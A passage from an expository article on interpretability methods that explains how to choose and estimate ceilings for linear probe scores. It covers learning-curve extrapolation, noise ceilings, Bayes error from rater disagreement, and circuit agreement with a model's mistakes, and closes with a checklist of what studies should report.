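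A tuned full probe is the fairest ceiling for someone who wants a detector, because anyone with the same labelled data could build it. A score of 132% then means that the small probe is the better detector with 500 examples. Claims about how much information a few features hold require the extrapolated ceiling instead.

### Fitting a learning curve

A learning curve plots a probe's test score against the number of training examples. To estimate where it levels off, a researcher can proceed as follows:

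1. Choose a series of training sizes, each larger than the last by the same factor.
2. At each size, draw many random training sets, tune the penalty afresh for each, and score every probe on examples that none of them used.
3. Average the scores at each size and fit a curve to the averages.
4. Fit the curve again without the largest size and check how well it predicts the score there.
5. Repeat the fit on resampled scores to see how far the estimated ceiling moves.

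Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, a large database of learning curves, used 25 repeats per size and sizes that grew by about 9% at a time. One of the curves they fitted is a power law with four parameters,

score(n) = a − b(n + d)^(−c).

Here a is the score with unlimited data, b sets how far small samples fall short of it, c sets how fast the shortfall shrinks, and d shifts the curve sideways.

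The shift d matters for probes. In the 200-feature example, the average R² of the full least-squares probe is exactly 0.5 − 100/(n − 201), which is this power law with a = 0.5, b = 100, c = 1 and d = −201. If a researcher leaves out d and fits the other three parameters to the true averages at 300, 400 and 500 examples, the curve passes through all three points but levels off at 0.32 instead of 0.5. The small probe would then score 133% of a ceiling that supposedly assumes unlimited data.

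The learning curve can be hard to fit even when the penalty is tuned. Over four doublings of the number of examples, from 125 to 2,000, the R² of the full ridge probe rises by 0.09, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. Someone who stopped at 500 examples would see no sign of levelling off, and a power law without the shift would have no ceiling.

### When extrapolation is unsafe

Power laws of this kind assume that more data always helps and that each further example helps less. Yan and colleagues tested these assumptions on 72 classification datasets and found significant violations in about 14% of the curves. The rate was 5.3% for logistic regression, barely above the 5% false positive rate their significance level allows. It was 17.0% for a ridge classifier and 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier closely related to least squares. The error of linear discriminant analysis peaked when there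 were about as many examples as features, as in the least-squares formula. The power law's typical squared error was more than ten times larger on curves that did not improve steadily.

Yan and colleagues used default settings and left open whether tuning would have removed these problems. Until someone tests that, it is safest not to fit a single curve to sizes on both sides of a peak. Curves can also change shape later. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes broken power laws, in which the exponent changes once the sample passes a certain size, and scores from smaller samples don't reveal this change in advance.

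*Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026) shows how uncertain a fit to three points is. Sion gave the language model Gemma-4-31B small mazes described in text and asked it to choose between two actions, to find out whether its activations just before the answer contained information about the path it did not choose. As a control, Sion first tested whether the probe could identify the first state on the chosen path from among 12 candidates, and required an accuracy of 0.80. With 5,376 activation features, accuracy on this control rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752 as the number of training mazes grew from about 218 to 421 to 852.

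A power law without the shift fits these three points exactly and levels off at 0.90. But it would level off at 1.01, which is impossible for an accuracy, if the last score were 0.02 higher, and at 0.82 if that score were 0.02 lower. An error of 0.02 is quite likely, since the 95% interval for a later score on 174 groups of related mazes extended about 0.03 in either direction.

Sion collected more data instead of extrapolating. With 700 groups of mazes for training, the control reached 0.886 on new mazes. Those groups probably contain about 2,500 usable mazes, for which the fitted curve predicts 0.84, so the extrapolation was somewhat pessimistic, and the lower of the two alternative ceilings was wrong. The control had earlier scored 0.752, which failed the requirement, so a failure to find the unchosen path would have meant little. With more data the control passed, and the probe still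 identified the unchosen path only 52.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Estimating the ceiling directly

Researchers can sometimes estimate the best linear probe's performance without learning its weights. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, prove that the number of examples needed for this estimate can grow with the square root of the number of features, whereas the number needed to learn the weights grows with the number of features itself.

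The idea is simplest for uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiply each example's features by its label. The result is a very noisy estimate of the vector of true weights. Now take two different examples, multiply their two vectors feature by feature, and add up the products. The errors of separate examples are independent, so on average this sum equals the sum of the squared true weights, which is the signal variance. With 500 examples there are 124,750 pairs to average over. In the 200-feature example, the resulting estimate of the best possible R² would typically be within about 0.07 of the true 0.5. (With more examples than features, the textbook adjusted R² does the same job with a typical error of about 0.04. The pairwise method is most useful with fewer examples than features.)

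Real features are correlated, but with enough unlabelled data a researcher can measure the correlations and rescale the features to remove them. That suits language models, since activations on unlabelled text are easy to collect. But for yes/no labels, Kong and Valiant also assume normally distributed features, equally common classes and labels that follow a logistic model. They prove that some assumption is necessary, because if nothing is known about the features' correlations or the size of the weights, no method can reliably tell perfectly predictable labels from pure noise until the number of examples is proportional to the number of features.

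### Planning the number of examples

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to choose the sample size for comparing two probes before collecting a full dataset. The researcher runs both probes on a small pilot sample and notes the gap between their accuracies. The researcher then takes a generalization bound, a formula for how far a trained probe is likely to fall short of the best probe of its kind, sets it to half the gap, and solves for the number of training examples. If neither probe can be off by more than half the gap, more data should not change which one scores higher.

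For logistic regression on 768 features, their formula gives the number of training examples needed as about 384 divided by the square of the gap. A gap of five percentage points therefore requires about 153,000. In their experiments, validation and test sets added half as many again.

Zhu and colleagues checked the formula's recommendations with a power analysis. They drew many test samples and counted how often a significance test detected the difference, aiming for at least 80%. A training set of 16,384 examples and a test set of 4,096 were enough to distinguish BERT from an older set of word vectors by how well probes recognised past tense. The formula recommended between 158,000 and 4.6 million training examples, depending on the pilot. Its recommendations vary this much because it divides by the square of a noisy gap.

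Zhu and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small neural network at detecting swapped words. The gaps between the two probes in the pilot were 0.7 to 2.2 points, and the recommended sample sizes ran from 0.8 to 7.8 million examples. They could not separate the two probes even with 16,384 test examples. They call such a comparison "collapsed" and advise repeating the pilot to see whether the difference persists, since collecting millions of examples would be pointless.

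The formula is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee. It counts the possible probes by multiplying 2³² values by 769 weights, but each weight can take any of the 2³² values, so the correct count is (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. With that count, the recommendations would be over 350 times larger. The mistake also means that increasing the number of features from 768 to 14,336 raises the recommendation by only 6%.

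A pilot comparing a small probe with a full one may also show the wrong probe ahead. In the 200-feature example, the small probe would lead by 0.26 in R² in a pilot with 500 examples, but the full probe leads by 0.05 with unlimited data. A researcher planning such a study should base it on the smallest eventual difference that would matter, and use the pilot to draw a learning curve for each probe.

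### The limit set by noisy labels

Neuroscientists who predict brain activity from features of a picture or sound face a similar problem, because the same stimulus never produces exactly the same measurement twice. They call the best score that this noise allows the noise ceiling. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, derive it for the correlation between predicted and measured responses:

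noise ceiling = √(signal variance / total variance).

For R², the ceiling is the same ratio without the square root. In the 200-feature example, the ceiling is 0.71 for the correlation and 0.5 for R². The R² ceiling equals the extrapolated ceiling only because the noise-free label is a linear function of the 200 features. If half of what the example treats as noise were something that raters agree on but the layer doesn't encode, the R² ceiling would be 0.75 and the small probe would score 57%.

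Separating signal from noise takes repeated measurements. One method is to split the repeats into two halves and correlate them. If the correlation is r, then 2r/(1 + r) estimates the share of signal in the average of all the repeats. A correlation of 0.6 gives a share of 0.75, and hence a noise ceiling of 0.87 for correlations. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* uses a formula that shows the effect of the number of repeats, m:

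ceiling on R² = q² / (q² + 1/m),

where q is the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise. In the 200-feature example q is 1, so the ceiling is 50% with one rating per sentence, 75% with the average of three and 91% with the average of ten. Cleaner labels also make the weights easier to learn. With three ratings for each of the 500 sentences, the unpenalized full probe's R² rises from 0.17 to 0.58, and the small probe's score against it falls from 258% to 113%.

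The noise ceiling assumes unlimited training data, so it ignores the error that comes from learning the weights on a limited sample. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues simulated responses from a known model with 128 features, then refitted that model to 126 stimuli. Even with the best ridge penalty, the true model scored below the ceiling. They noted that a more realistic ceiling would account for training set size, but that nobody had proposed one.

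The ceiling is also an estimate, so a model can score above it by chance. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues therefore advise reporting the raw score and the ceiling as well as their ratio. A correlation of 0.1 under a ceiling of 0.2 and one of 0.4 under a ceiling of 0.8 both come to 50%, but the second is much stronger evidence.

*Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* states another assumption, that the response to a stimulus stays the same from one repeat to the next. With human labels, a rater whose standards change between the first and second rating adds to the apparent noise and lowers the ceiling, while a misunderstanding that all the raters share counts as signal.

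For classifiers, the corresponding limit is the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible predictor. If 70% of raters would call a sentence toxic, a predictor that answers "toxic" is wrong on 30% of the labels for that sentence, and no predictor can do better. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* estimates such a limit from how often people gave different labels to the same stimulus.

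Too few labels make the raters look more certain than they are. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the Bayes error from the proportion of labellers who chose each answer, and bounds the resulting bias in terms of the number of labels. If opinion on each sentence splits 70 to 30 and three raters label it, the minority share averages 21% instead of 30%, so the estimated ceiling is 79% instead of 70%. With a single rater, it would be 100%.

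The estimate can err in the other direction too. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes a case where an earlier method's estimate of the lowest possible error was higher than the test error of an actual image classifier. This can happen when the proportions used as labels overstate the uncertainty.

Ceilings based on disagreement between people can change considerably with the estimation method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that correcting for careless annotators lowered the ceiling under the simplest method but could raise it under two others. It proposes that researchers claim "X% of the ceiling" only if the claim holds under the least favourable method and at the least favourable end of the 95% interval, and otherwise give a range.

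We learn little from a noise ceiling when the labels have almost no noise. Derogar Odolou and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next word, so the same question produced the same answer every time. The only noise in their labels came from grading, so the ceiling was probably close to a perfect score. Their best probes had AUROCs of about 0.84 on trivia questions. We can't tell from this gap whether the layers lacked the missing information or the probes failed to extract it.

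### Agreement with the model, mistakes included

For a circuit, the natural ceiling is the whole model's behavior. The circuit-model distance and similar measures treat overshooting that ceiling as an error, but they compare average scores. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares individual answers, and separates the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Where the model is wrong, the circuit must give the same wrong answer. Agreement can't exceed 100%, and a circuit loses points for correcting the model's mistakes.

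On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one in 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table gives mean-ablation results for the original 26-head circuit and for circuits from three automatic searches. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong | Circuit's own error rate |
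|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% | 0.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% | 2.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% | 1.8% |

All four circuits fail to reproduce most of the model's mistakes, even though the three searches were designed to match the model's full output, not just the right answer. The two circuits with faithfulness above 100% are not better at the task than the model. The Edge Pruning circuit favours the right name by a wider margin than the model on average, but it picks the wrong name about twice as often as the model, whose error rate is 0.9%.

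The model's mistakes may tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance would flip, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close. Closeness explained much of the difference in agreement on some other tasks. In one test on science questions, a Llama circuit agreed with 54.9% of the model's mistakes and 80.0% of its correct answers, but only 46.7% of the equally close correct answers. On the indirect-object task, however, agreement was still lower on mistakes than on equally close correct answers in every setting they tested.

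The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain the low agreement on them. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total weight in one search, agreement on them rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding the right components worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads, at particular word positions, that would restore the errors the original circuit failed to reproduce. On 26,000 new prompts, 63 additions raised agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reached at most 41%, and shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name reached 20%.

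Some of the mistakes depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object, for example by using information from "snack" in place of "bone", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly recovered cases. The original circuit had left out this influence, and a faithfulness score of 96% did not reveal the omission.

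Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the two agreement rates separately, at several circuit sizes, along with the ablation method and the number of prompts in each group. Both rates are needed because a circuit can reproduce more mistakes just by being wrong more often. Overall agreement is not enough when mistakes are rare. The 63 additions recovered 137 mistakes but lost 106 correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only 31 in 26,000.

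### What a study should report

A reader needs at least seven items to interpret a small probe's percentage:

- The number of features in the full representation (p), because dividing it by the number of training examples shows how unreliable the full probe's weights may be.
- The number of features in the subset (k), because the small probe's advantage depends on how few weights it has to learn, and a fair control must use the same number.
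- The number of training examples (n), separately for each class, because the rarer class can be the bottleneck. On spam and honesty tasks, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with one to ten positive examples, adding many negatives worked better on average than keeping the classes balanced.
- The penalty for each probe, including its type, its strength and how the researchers chose it, because in the 200-feature example the penalty alone can move the score from 132% to over 500%.
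- The floor, because chance may be too easy to beat. In one of Sion's tests, a simple baseline that saw only features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195 when chance was 0.028.
- The ceiling, with the raw scores of both probes, so that readers can recalculate the percentage with a different ceiling.
- The average score and spread of random subsets of the same size, because other controls can flatter the selection. In Derogar Odolou and colleagues' study, the lowest-ranked neurons scored barely above chance, which made the ranking look essential, but random neurons did slightly better than the top-ranked ones.
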